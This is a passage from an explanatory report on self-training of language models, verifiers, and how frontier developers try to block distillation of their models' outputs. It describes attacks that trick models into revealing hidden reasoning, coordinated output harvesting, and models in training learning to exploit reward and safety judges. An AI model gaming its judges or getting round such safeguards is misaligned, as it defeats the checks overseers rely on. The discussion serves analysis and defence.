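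Lu and Liu's results with their largest student suggest that the probabilities alone wouldn't add much. When an 8-billion-parameter model learned from a 3.8-billion-parameter one trained on the same amount of text, its accuracy rose by 1.8 percent. A 0.7-billion-parameter teacher lowered it by 0.3 percent. All three smaller teachers also made the student slightly worse at predicting new text from its own training source. A previous flagship is probably more useful for writing and judging training material, which Lu and Liu didn't test. Repeating the process over several generations risks model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get worse.

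Relying on the old model is riskiest for the developer where that model is consistently wrong. More attempts won't produce a right answer, and averaging several models of the same family won't help if they share the mistake. In mathematics or code, a verifier can catch the mistake, and the new model can then learn from any right answers it finds itself. If a model consistently misjudges something no program can check, such as a legal argument or a medical risk, the developer needs someone who knows the subject better to correct it.

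## Whether a model can improve by training on its own output

When a frontier developer trains a new model on its previous model's output, no stronger model has corrected that output. In some experiments, models trained this way got steadily worse. In others, they went from failing most competition maths problems to solving most of them. The main difference was whether something outside the model checked its output.

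### How models lose information by copying themselves

Shumailov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) trained each generation of a model on text written by the one before, and called the result model collapse. As *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises it, the rare parts of the original data disappear, and what the models have learned drifts towards a degenerate version of that data. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), this happens because generated text tends to leave out rare content, so the next model never learns it.

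A very simple language model counts how often each word appears in its training data, then writes words at those frequencies. Suppose a word makes up 0.1 percent of real text. The first model trains on 1,000 words of real text, and each later model trains on 1,000 words written by its predecessor. The first sample contains the word once on average, but the count varies by chance, so the word's frequency drifts at random from one model to the next. If the word appears three times, the model trained on that sample uses it too often. There is a 37 percent chance ($0.999^{1000}$) that the word doesn't appear at all. The model then gives it a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model can learn it.

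The table gives the chance that the word has disappeared.

| Words in each training set | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% | 98% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | 4% | 18% | 82% |
| 100,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 14% |

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, analysed simple cases like this one and found that forgetting is slow when each generation trains on many samples. Real models train on far more than 100,000 words, but they also have to retain much rarer information.

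These models collapse because each one is trained only on the last one's output. A developer has no reason to throw away its original data, and in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the effect of keeping it. Replacing the real data with each generation's output led towards collapse, but adding that output to the real data avoided it across a range of model sizes, architectures and settings.

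The word-counting model shows why this works. If the word appears in the real data, it can't disappear from the training set. Its frequency also wanders much less. Let $p$ be the word's true frequency and $n$ the number of words in each sample. Each new sample adds a random error to the frequency, with a variance of about $p/n$. If every sample replaces the last, the errors pile up, and after $t$ generations the variance is about $t$ times as large. If the developer keeps everything, the newest sample is only one part in $t$ of the training data, so its error adds only $1/t^2$ as much variance. The total then never exceeds

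$$\frac{p}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots\right)\approx 1.64\,\frac{p}{n}$$

In a sample of 100,000 words, the word appears in the real data about 100 times, give or take 10. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, the uncertainty grows to about 100 after 100 generations, as large as the count. If the developer keeps all the data, the uncertainty is about 13.

Keeping the real data stops the decline, but it doesn't make the model any better than one trained on the real data alone.

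### Adding a verifier

Even a perfect student only equals its teacher, so a model can't improve by training on its own text. When a model is its own teacher, the student's and teacher's probabilities match from the start, so training changes nothing on average. But any real batch of text differs from the average by chance, and training on it moves the model in a random direction. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps out the experiments in Thinking Machines' post on on-policy distillation, records that fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own answers made it worse.

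A model can improve by training on its own output if a verifier selects which of its attempts to train on. An early example for language models was STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. They had a model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the process.

Reinforcement learning also uses a model's failed attempts, by making them less likely. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known test of how much reinforcement learning can improve a model without demonstrations.

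### How R1-Zero learned to reason

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a pretrained model with no fine-tuning. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million attempts in all. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 percent.

Nobody told the model how to reason, but during training its answers grew longer, and it started checking its work and trying other approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. DeepSeek also helped at step 8,200 by doubling the maximum length of an attempt, after which both the score and the length of the answers jumped.

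R1-Zero's output was hard to read, and the model was weak at anything other than reasoning. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on rewritten versions of a few thousand R1-Zero solutions, and then alternated reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The table gives scores at each stage on tests including a Chinese high-school maths olympiad (CNMO) and a test of following instructions (IF-Eval).

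| | R1-Zero | R1 after seed examples | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |

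R1 began its reinforcement learning 19 points behind R1-Zero on AIME and took most of the remaining training to catch up. It never caught up on the olympiad or the science questions (GPQA). Those tests are small, and the difference on GPQA is only eight or nine questions, so it could be chance. But nothing in the table suggests that the model needed human help to learn mathematics. DeepSeek describes its motive for using the seed examples as mainly "product-driven", because users liked the result better. The examples clearly helped with following instructions, which R1-Zero's training had never rewarded.

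### Other models' text in the pretraining data

R1-Zero was trained without demonstrations, but it may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data. It also found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and acknowledged that V3-Base may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. During peer review at *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

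The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that reinforcement learning depends on the right answer already being among the model's likelier guesses. DeepSeek attributes its base model's guesses to the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining data, which exposed the model to many worked solutions.

How much of that came from OpenAI is unknown, because DeepSeek didn't publish the data with the paper. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* calls the paper's disclosure of its training data opaque. The OpenAI answers were probably ordinary worked solutions rather than long reasoning traces, because OpenAI's first reasoning model hid its reasoning and came out only three months before DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024.

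### Microsoft's attempt without a teacher

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a cleaner test. Microsoft pretrained its model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, added no synthetic text, and tried to remove AI-written text from the data. The model then learned to reason through reinforcement learning without having seen reasoning traces. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, promoted this when he announced the model, writing in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026), "We don't distill from other labs."

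The model scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 52.8 percent, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.4. It was well behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on GPQA, with 84.2 percent to 92.8, and on a test of command-line work, with 46.0 to 75.1. So a developer can get close to the frontier in maths and code without copying another company's model. But because this model trails the frontier, its results can't show whether the same method would advance it.

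Beren, a blogger who works at the AI developer Zyphra, is moderately sceptical that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace, since such traces are now all over the internet. Microsoft's claim is also narrow. The trained model didn't imitate the reasoning of language models, but they helped choose what it learned from by extracting questions from textbooks, rewriting them, solving them to estimate their difficulty, and judging some of the answers.

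In a step especially relevant to frontier developers, Microsoft repeatedly took solutions that its model had written during reinforcement learning and used them to fine-tune an earlier version that had not yet learned to reason. About a million solutions were enough for the earlier version to match the model that wrote them. Microsoft used this step to recover from unstable training runs and to carry progress over to a newer and better pretrained model, so that the next generation could start where the last one had stopped.

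This is training on a model's own output, and Microsoft saw mild versions of the problems that the collapse experiments predict:

- Using many more than a million solutions risked narrowing the range of what the model wrote, which left it less to explore when reinforcement learning resumed.
- Solutions from the final model alone worked worse than solutions from several strong versions of it.
- The model could forget how to handle long documents, so Microsoft mixed earlier training data back in, much as Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the real data.

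Surprisingly, including solutions with wrong answers worked about as well as using only correct ones. This is consistent with the case for verifiers, because the model that wrote the solutions had already been through reinforcement learning, so the verifier had shaped its reasoning even when it got the answer wrong.

### Tasks that a model writes for itself

Both R1-Zero and Microsoft's model learned from questions that mostly came from people. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need human questions either. A single model proposes tasks and then solves them, and training rewards it for both.

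*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the researchers applied the method to programming, where the model writes three kinds of task. The solver may have to work out a program's output for a given input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Suppose the model writes a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Running it on 3, 1, 3 gives 1, 3, which provides the correct answer for the first kind of task without a person having to write it. For the second kind, the solver gets the program and the output 1, 3. Any list that produces this output is correct, and running the program on the solver's list checks the answer.

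The model could write tasks that are trivial or impossible, which would make the training pointless. It is therefore rewarded for proposing tasks that are difficult but still learnable, so the tasks should get harder as the solver improves.

"Zero data" is a slight exaggeration, because the model learned to program from people's code during pretraining. The more serious limitation is that a correct answer doesn't make a task worth learning. A model could spend a long time on increasingly intricate list puzzles and get no better at fixing real software. It is also unclear whether the method teaches a model anything its base version couldn't already do. *Towards Understanding Self-play* examines this question, but limited computing power restricted the study to models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so even a clear answer might not hold for frontier models.

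### Where the new information comes from

In all these cases, the new information comes from the verifier and from the search for attempts that pass it. The model's text alone adds none. One can even put a limit on how much the verifier contributes. If a share $p$ of a model's attempts are right, then learning whether one attempt was right provides, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

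bits of information. This is 1 bit when half the attempts succeed, 0.47 when a tenth do, 0.08 when one in a hundred does, and zero when all of them succeed or all fail. Microsoft's procedure fits this well. The model first made 16 attempts at a problem. If between 5 and 80 percent of them succeeded, it went on to make 128, and Microsoft trained on the problem only if the final rate was between 10 and 80 percent.

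Marking R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts right or wrong gave it at most 5.3 million bits of information, or about 0.7 megabytes. Its pretraining data had 14.8 trillion tokens. The marks can't have taught it much mathematics. It mostly learned from them which of its existing ways of working led to right answers, which agrees with DeepSeek's view that pretrained models have a lot of unused potential.

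Skills can build on each other, so a frontier developer's gains may continue even after verifiers have brought out everything the model learned in pretraining. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem in about one attempt in a thousand. If training on easier problems raises its success on each step to 80 percent, it solves the hard problem in about one attempt in nine. Training can then use that problem as well, even if the model has never read a solution to it.

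The search requires computing power. In Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning run, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips generated attempts and the other 768 updated the model. Microsoft describes the improvement as log-linear, which means that each doubling of the training adds about the same amount to the score. If 1,000 steps of training take a model to 60 percent and 2,000 take it to 65, it would need 4,000 to reach 70 and 8,000 to reach 75. A developer can replace people with computing in this way, but each further gain of the same size takes twice as much computing as the last.

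### Who writes the verifiers

How far this can go without new human input depends on what it takes to check a new task.

| Kind of work | What checks an attempt | What each new task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | A proof checker | A precise statement of the theorem |
| Maths with a final answer | A comparison with the known answer | The answer |
| Software | Tests | Tests of what the software should do |
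| Office work with simple software tools | The final state of a database | A description of the correct result |
| Writing, advice and manners | A model trained on people's preferences, or a model with a rubric | Preferences or criteria |
| Strategy and long research projects | The outcome, months or years later | Time, or an expert's opinion in the meantime |

Theorem proving with a proof checker is the best case for training a model on its own output, because the same small program can check a proof of any theorem. A model could write its own theorems, try to prove them, and learn from the results for as long as the developer kept paying for computing. It would still need a way to tell interesting theorems from dull ones.

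Ordinary mathematical proofs are much harder to check, so DeepSeek left them out of R1's training. Proofs made up a third of the problems Microsoft collected. It had models rewrite them as questions with checkable answers and dropped those it couldn't convert. Both companies therefore gave up training directly on proofs, which mathematicians spend most of their time producing.

People have already written answer keys for maths problems with final answers. Microsoft assembled more than 5 million questions and answers from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competition archives and commercial vendors, including about 550,000 very hard ones. The keys contain mistakes, so when Microsoft's strongest solver rarely matched a key, a judging model compared the solver's most common answer with the key's, without being told which was which. Microsoft dropped the problem if the judge chose the solver's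 answer. This removes bad keys, but it can also remove good problems that both models get wrong in the same way, which a frontier developer would particularly want to keep.

Microsoft started with 102 million pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and narrowed them to the 4.87 million that came with tests and a description of the problem. A model then tried to rebuild each project so that it would run. It succeeded for 2.08 million, of which 265,617 passed the remaining checks. Models did nearly all the work of turning the pull requests into environments, but people had found the bugs, fixed them and written the tests, mostly for free and for their own reasons.

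Models can write the whole training environment when success is easy to define. Microsoft's models generated over 150 simulated workplaces and 130,000 tasks from plain-English descriptions of situations such as travel booking or inventory management. If a customer asks to move a flight to Tuesday, a program can check the simulated database to see whether the booking moved. It is much harder to check whether the model should have warned the customer that the Tuesday flight arrives after the last train, because somebody has to think of that and put it into the task. Microsoft also trained on environments that people had prepared, but it doesn't compare the two kinds.

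Models can do most of the labour of building verifiers, but the standard a verifier applies usually still comes from people. Beren thinks reinforcement learning is now limited by the variety of environments, their resistance to cheating, and noise in the verifiers, and rarely by the difficulty of getting a model's first few successes.

### When the judge is a trained model

A judge's mistakes do more damage than they might seem to, because reinforcement learning compares each answer with the others in its group.

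The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with four answers that score 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. DeepSeek's formula turns these scores into the weights in the third column. Suppose the judge mistakenly gives the bad answer full marks, perhaps because it sounds confident.

| Answer | Correct score | Weight | Score with one mistake | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +0.9 | 1 | +0.6 |
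| Second (bad) | 0 | −1.5 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Third (half right) | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| Fourth | 1 | +0.9 | 1 | +0.6 |

Training now reinforces the bad answer as much as the good ones and heavily penalizes the half-right answer, which the judge scored correctly. Random mistakes by the judge would average out over many groups, but it overrates confident wrong answers every time, so the model learns to write them.

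Microsoft compared a reward model trained only on human preferences, which scored answers from 1 to 5, with separate judges that checked whether answers broke the company's safety policies. The reward model gave a score of at least 3 to 87.8 percent of the answers that broke the policies. It wasn't trained to enforce them, so the result shows the risk of relying on one score more than a defect in the model. Microsoft therefore gave any answer that failed the safety check the lowest possible reward, however well it was written. But the safety judges are also models, and the model in training can learn to get past them in the same way.

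Microsoft also used rubrics written by models. To teach its model to follow complicated instructions, it started with a list of constraint types written by people. A model used the list to write instructions, realistic situations and grading criteria, which were criticised and rewritten in a later step. Microsoft used simple rules to check constraints where it could, such as a ten-word limit. For the other criteria, a judging model decided whether an answer met each one, and Microsoft averaged its judgments over several passes. Microsoft also paid experts to write instructions, and found that the experts' complex instructions helped the model get started, while the synthetic ones covered more situations.

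Microsoft found that judging answers with rubrics tended to push the model towards longer answers with more formatting, so it penalised answers whose length was unusual for the request. For style, judges that scored answers 0, 1 or 2 worked better than finer scales or rubrics written for each prompt, because they were harder for the model to exploit. This is slight evidence against the idea that ever more detailed rubrics can replace a verifier, but it only concerns style. A detailed rubric may work better where the criteria are facts, as in a medical emergency.

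Factual questions have a partial solution. To reward honesty, Microsoft had a model look up and verify reference answers in advance, then had a judge compare the trained model's answers with them. The facts came from documents written by people, so the judge only had to decide whether two answers agreed.

DeepSeek handled the problem by doing less reinforcement learning. It did not use reward models for reasoning because models learn to exploit them. For general questions, it used them in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because it found that using them for longer could lead to exploitation. For tasks with no reliable signal, it had people write supervised data. Even Microsoft, which avoided other companies' models on principle, trained its reward model on judgments from several vendors' annotators.

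### Work that takes months to check

An accurate verifier can still be too slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took so long to run, and it says this is why R1 was not much better than V3 at such work. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had needed a ten-minute test, the tests would have taken about 100 years on one machine, or five weeks on a thousand, so paying for more machines could solve the problem. Microsoft's later model learned software engineering from large numbers of such tests.

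More machines don't help a developer train a model on business strategies that take a year to succeed or fail. Each attempt would need its own company, and the market would have changed by the time the results came in. The developer can have a model or an expert judge the plans instead, but predicting whether a plan will work is most of the skill the developer is trying to teach. If the judge is the developer's own best model, it will mainly reward plans that fit the model's existing judgment.

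Long research projects vary in how quickly their results can be checked. A drug trial can take years, and no simulation is yet good enough to replace it. AI research is often quicker to check, because a developer can train a small model in a few hours and measure whether a new method improved it. OpenAI's self-improvement tests already include tasks of roughly this kind. A frontier developer may therefore be able to train models to do parts of its own research, using the same methods that taught R1-Zero mathematics, well before it can train them to run a business. It would still have to test whether a method that works on a small model also works on a large one, which can take a full training run.

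## What followers can still copy when the best models are closed off

A follower can skip much of the slow work of learning from its own attempts if it can buy access to a stronger model. In 2026 the American developers made their models much harder to learn from by tightening the protection around the models' reasoning, blocking customers who seemed to be collecting output for training, and limiting some of their most capable systems to a few chosen organisations. If distillation is the main reason followers stay close to the frontier, these measures should hurt them. But followers can still learn from the text that stays visible and from teacher models that no American company controls.

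### What answers and summaries can teach

According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, the company's customers normally see only the answer, a summary of the reasoning, and the model's use of tools. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning before sending it to developers, so their software can return it with the next message but they can't read it.

Attackers can still try to trick a model into revealing its reasoning. OpenAI tested this with automated attackers, which succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. If each attempt costs 20 cents, the price of a trace in the earlier example, and failed attempts yield nothing, the average cost of a recovered trace would have risen from about 37 cents to $100, half the price of the expert's solution. But OpenAI ran this test itself, and people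 who keep inventing new attacks may succeed more often than its automated attackers.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder to copy only if followers learn much less from the visible text. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on text from three commercial models to find out what it could learn from their output. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on the harder MATH set.

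| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview's working | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's working | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's working | 54.8% | 14.8% |
| Full reasoning from an open 7-billion-parameter model | about 57% | 15.2% |

Allouah and colleagues call the reasoning text from the commercial models "traces" in one place and "summaries" in another, so it isn't certain how much of the reasoning these students saw. When they compared the formats, students learned less from summaries than from full traces, but still a useful amount, and they generally learned less from answers alone.

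A summary can be enough for a short problem. In one GSM8K problem, George has visited 6 countries, Joseph half as many as George, Patrick three times as many as Joseph, and Zack twice as many as Patrick. A summary that gives 3, 9 and 18 contains the whole method, which the answer alone does not, and the full trace mostly adds restatements and double-checking. A summary of a long competition solution leaves out much more, including the approaches that failed and how the model detected the failures.

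On MATH, the students trained on a commercial model's working scored only 1 to 5 points higher than the one trained on answers. Training on the open model's full reasoning did no better, so the limit was probably the student's size rather than anything missing from the text. The student's starting score also suggests that it wasn't showing its work or giving answers in the required form, which almost any teacher can fix. A larger student that already reasons well would have more to gain from what summaries omit, but this experiment can't measure how much.

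The open teacher in the last row is one of the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Anyone can download it, and it taught this student about as much as the three commercial models did.

A developer could also alter the text it shows so that other models learn less from it, but this hurts customers too. One method that Allouah and colleagues tested lowered the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 87 to 82 percent and took nearly three times as long to generate the text. In one example, the altered reasoning broke down into the word "raid" repeated over and over. Another group's method cut the typical reasoning trace from 240 words to 2. A trace that lets a customer check the model's reasoning also lets a student model learn from it. Allouah and colleagues concluded that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

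### Blocking the harvesters

Anthropic looks for people harvesting its models' outputs by examining patterns across their requests. In February it gave the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own but not when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic said in October that early evidence suggests its newer defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that this figure refers to reasoning tokens. Anthropic said the system wrongly flags less than 0.1 percent of legitimate use, and compared its robustness to that of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build bioweapons. The company has banned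 tens of thousands of accounts.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic restricts how reasoning data can move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning, and limits persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries.

Some of these restrictions also burden honest developers. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, software that returns Claude's encrypted reasoning must now leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. Developers often have good reasons to change it, such as shortening a long conversation, adding a reminder, or giving Claude different tools halfway through. Many must now adapt their software or their requests will fail. They can have Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly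 increase output tokens, which developers pay for. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts.

If the low false-positive rate applies to each request, a company that sends a million requests a day could still have almost 1,000 of them blocked by mistake. Anthropic also says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

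Users can find it hard to tell when a safeguard has affected them. Fable 5 came with safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. Anthropic made some safeguards invisible to release the model quickly with few false positives. In a June statement quoted by Simon Willison (2026), it apologised and called this "the wrong tradeoff".

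Anthropic measured the 90 to 99 percent reduction on its own platform, and it can count only the harvesting it recognises. If it mistakes a harvester for an ordinary customer, it leaves that traffic out of the count, which makes the defence look better than it is. The range is also wide, since a follower left with 10 percent of its data has ten times as much as one left with 1 percent. The reduction applies to hidden reasoning, but followers can still buy answers and summaries.

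Even a 99 percent cut would leave a large campaign with a lot of data. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had each yielded 10,000 tokens of reasoning, one percent would be 15 billion tokens, three quarters of the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. This overstates what Alibaba would have left, because many exchanges probably yielded no reasoning. But Muennighoff and colleagues got most of their improvement from the first thousand traces, so a follower that only needs a start in a new field may lose little. The effect on smaller campaigns would be greater. A cut of 90 to 99 percent would reduce Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges to between 4,000 and 40,000.

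If a harvester gets only a tenth to a hundredth as much reasoning for the same money, a 20-cent trace rises to between $2 and $20, which is still much less than the $200 an expert's solution costs.

### Keeping the strongest models back

A follower can't collect output from a model it can't access. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few selected organisations, and OpenAI said in September that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. Both companies were mainly worried about cyberattacks, and slower copying was a side effect. Anthropic wanted to watch how people used Mythos and to let its partners find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers could exploit them.

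Suppose a follower needs four months to turn a new teacher's output into a competing model. If the teacher's developer limits the model to selected customers for the first three months, the follower's version arrives seven months after the first release instead of four. During those three months, the follower can keep learning from the strongest model on general sale, so the delay applies only to what the restricted model does better.

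Restricted release therefore protects best against copying when a new model is far ahead of the last public one. The developer also gives up the most sales in that case, because it is holding back the product customers want. Anthropic soon put a Mythos-level model on general sale as Fable 5, with extra safeguards.

Withholding one skill is less effective than withholding the whole model. OpenAI, like Anthropic, says that a student model trained on many harmless outputs, such as ordinary coding and defensive security work, may learn skills that also apply to attacks. A follower denied access to Astra's cyber features might still learn some of the same abilities from the code Astra writes.

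### Open models as teachers

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no developer can ban a follower from using it. The follower can read all of the model's reasoning, run as many queries as its own computers can handle, and see the output probabilities that on-policy distillation requires.

Thinking Machines used data generated by open models to train Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that it released in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company used this data, including some from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, reports that the company started fine-tuning with the synthetic data, then spent most of the remaining computing on reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts in environments made by people and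 by models.

Thinking Machines did its own pretraining for Inkling, on 45 trillion tokens, and published these scores alongside those of other models. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions. MCP Atlas tests the use of software tools, and FORTRESS tests whether a model refuses requests related to weapons and violence.

| | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 (a teacher) | GLM 5.2 (open) | Claude Fable 5 |
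|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 29.7% | 29.4% | 40.1% | 53.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 87.2% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 54.3% | 50.7% | 62.1% | 80.0% |
| MCP Atlas | 74.1% | 64.0% | 77.8% | 83.3% |
| FORTRESS, harmful requests | 78.0% | 54.1% | 71.3% | 96.0% |

Inkling roughly equals its teacher, Kimi K2.5, on academic questions and beats it on tasks that use tools, which fits the idea that copying gives a model a starting point and reinforcement learning improves on it. Inkling also refuses harmful requests much more often than Kimi, so Thinking Machines' safety training seems to have outweighed whatever Inkling inherited. But we can't tell from the scores how much Kimi contributed, because Thinking Machines published no version of Inkling trained without it.

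Inkling is still far behind Fable 5, and an open teacher can't easily close that gap because the best open models are also behind Fable 5. If Claude were cut off, a developer behind the best open model could keep learning from that model and might hardly notice. The developers of the best open models, such as Moonshot and Zhipu, would lose the most because they have no better open teacher. The developers who copy them would lose later, as new open models improved more slowly.

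*America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia, describes this chain. It says Chinese developers learn from American models without permission and release open models, which Western companies then lawfully learn from. It cites a report that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69 percent of new open-model adaptations by February 2026, up from 1 percent in January 2024. China could also break the chain. The essay cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models, though they have announced no policy. If they did, models that Western developers have already downloaded would keep working but gradually fall behind.

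Open models can also do much of the work that followers now give to Claude. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that most distillation is benign and uses many tokens to process and refine data a lab already has. He said many companies' models can do this, although one tends to be best.

### A follower's own models and experts

A follower with a good model of its own can also use it as a teacher, as Xiaomi and Microsoft did. The student may learn more easily from this teacher's reasoning than from an outside model's.

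*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher on two coding tests after training on reasoning written in the style of its own model family than after training on Claude Fable 5's reasoning. Scores on three general knowledge tests were about the same. Wang, an independent researcher, trained each student only once. On one coding test, the Fable 5 student's score fell from 66 to 34 percent partway through training and then recovered to 65, so a 3.7-point lead could easily be chance.

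The same study has better evidence that losing access to Claude would hurt followers. The student model scored 18 and 28 points lower on the two coding tests after learning only from Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in its family, than after learning from Fable 5. These gaps are less likely to be due to chance, although they too come from single runs. The student also tended to get stuck repeating itself after training on Qwen3.8-Max's output, which may explain part of the difference. If the result holds for larger models, followers can choose a more suitable style of reasoning but still benefit from a teacher that is better at the task.

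Hiring experts is the slowest way to replace the outputs of closed models. At $200 a solution, a follower could replace a starting set of a thousand traces for $200,000. But followers also use Claude to write tasks and grading criteria, and it is harder to find enough people to do that in dozens of professions, because China's data vendors are still small.

### What governments have done

In April 2026, the White House set out a policy on distillation in NSTM-4, the memorandum in which Kratsios conceded that foreign developers can't copy the full capabilities of American AI. According to *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a critical essay from a research centre at Fudan University, the memorandum accepts legitimate distillation as an essential part of the AI industry but objects to "deliberate, industrial-scale" extraction through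 proxy accounts. It calls on the government and companies to share information and coordinate their defences, and proposes exploring ways to hold foreign distillers accountable.

The essay cites a Bloomberg report from early April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft to work on safety. The day before Kratsios released the memorandum, a House committee approved three bills, including the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The State Department also told its embassies to raise the matter with other governments and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In July, Bessent threatened sanctions.

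Sanctions may appeal to the government partly because a lawsuit would be hard to win. The Institute for Law & AI thinks distillation, as the laboratories describe it, is very unlikely to support a trade-secret claim under current law. Distillation often breaks a provider's terms of service, but the institute argues that calling every such breach theft would leave the word without limits. It sees a stronger case where distillers use false identities or get around access restrictions. The offence would then be the use of fraudulent accounts, and a follower that trained on lawfully obtained answers would be much harder to pursue.

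Like the officials at the Chengdu meetings, the Fudan essay defends distillation as a standard technique, though it is not a government statement. It also accuses the United States of double standards, noting that Stanford trained Alpaca on an OpenAI model's output and that the American company Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. The Cursor example is weaker than it sounds because Moonshot had released Kimi's weights for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' output to build competitors.

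The essay also argues that distillation can't replace the innovations in model design behind DeepSeek and Qwen. Although it says Americans overestimate distillation, it predicts that American restrictions will first cause a sudden rise in the cost of the last stages of training and a shortage of high-quality synthetic data, and then push Chinese developers to innovate more.

Sequoia proposes a legal market alongside enforcement, in which frontier developers would sell training rights to verified companies in the United States and allied countries, with limits on which skills buyers could copy and how recent the teacher model could be. Western developers would then depend less on Chinese models. But frontier developers would have to agree to help their competitors, so Sequoia suggests the government could eventually make such sales a condition of major federal AI contracts.

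### Why text is harder to control than chips

Controls on model output are meant to protect the same lead as US limits on sales of advanced chips to China, but output is harder to control. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and an owner can use each chip for only one job at a time, while anyone who has a trace, which is just text, can copy it for free. Ordinary customers also buy the same kind of text in enormous quantities, so a developer has to distinguish people harvesting it to train their own models from people with legitimate reasons to ask for code, explanations and data analysis.

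An American developer can ban an account after discovering that it was used for distillation, but it can't remove what a student model has already learned from the text. If the follower then releases its model openly, other developers can learn from it without querying the original teacher. Anthropic says Zhipu used leading American models to develop the cyber skills of GLM-5.3, which a US government centre has assessed as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. New safeguards on Claude don't affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

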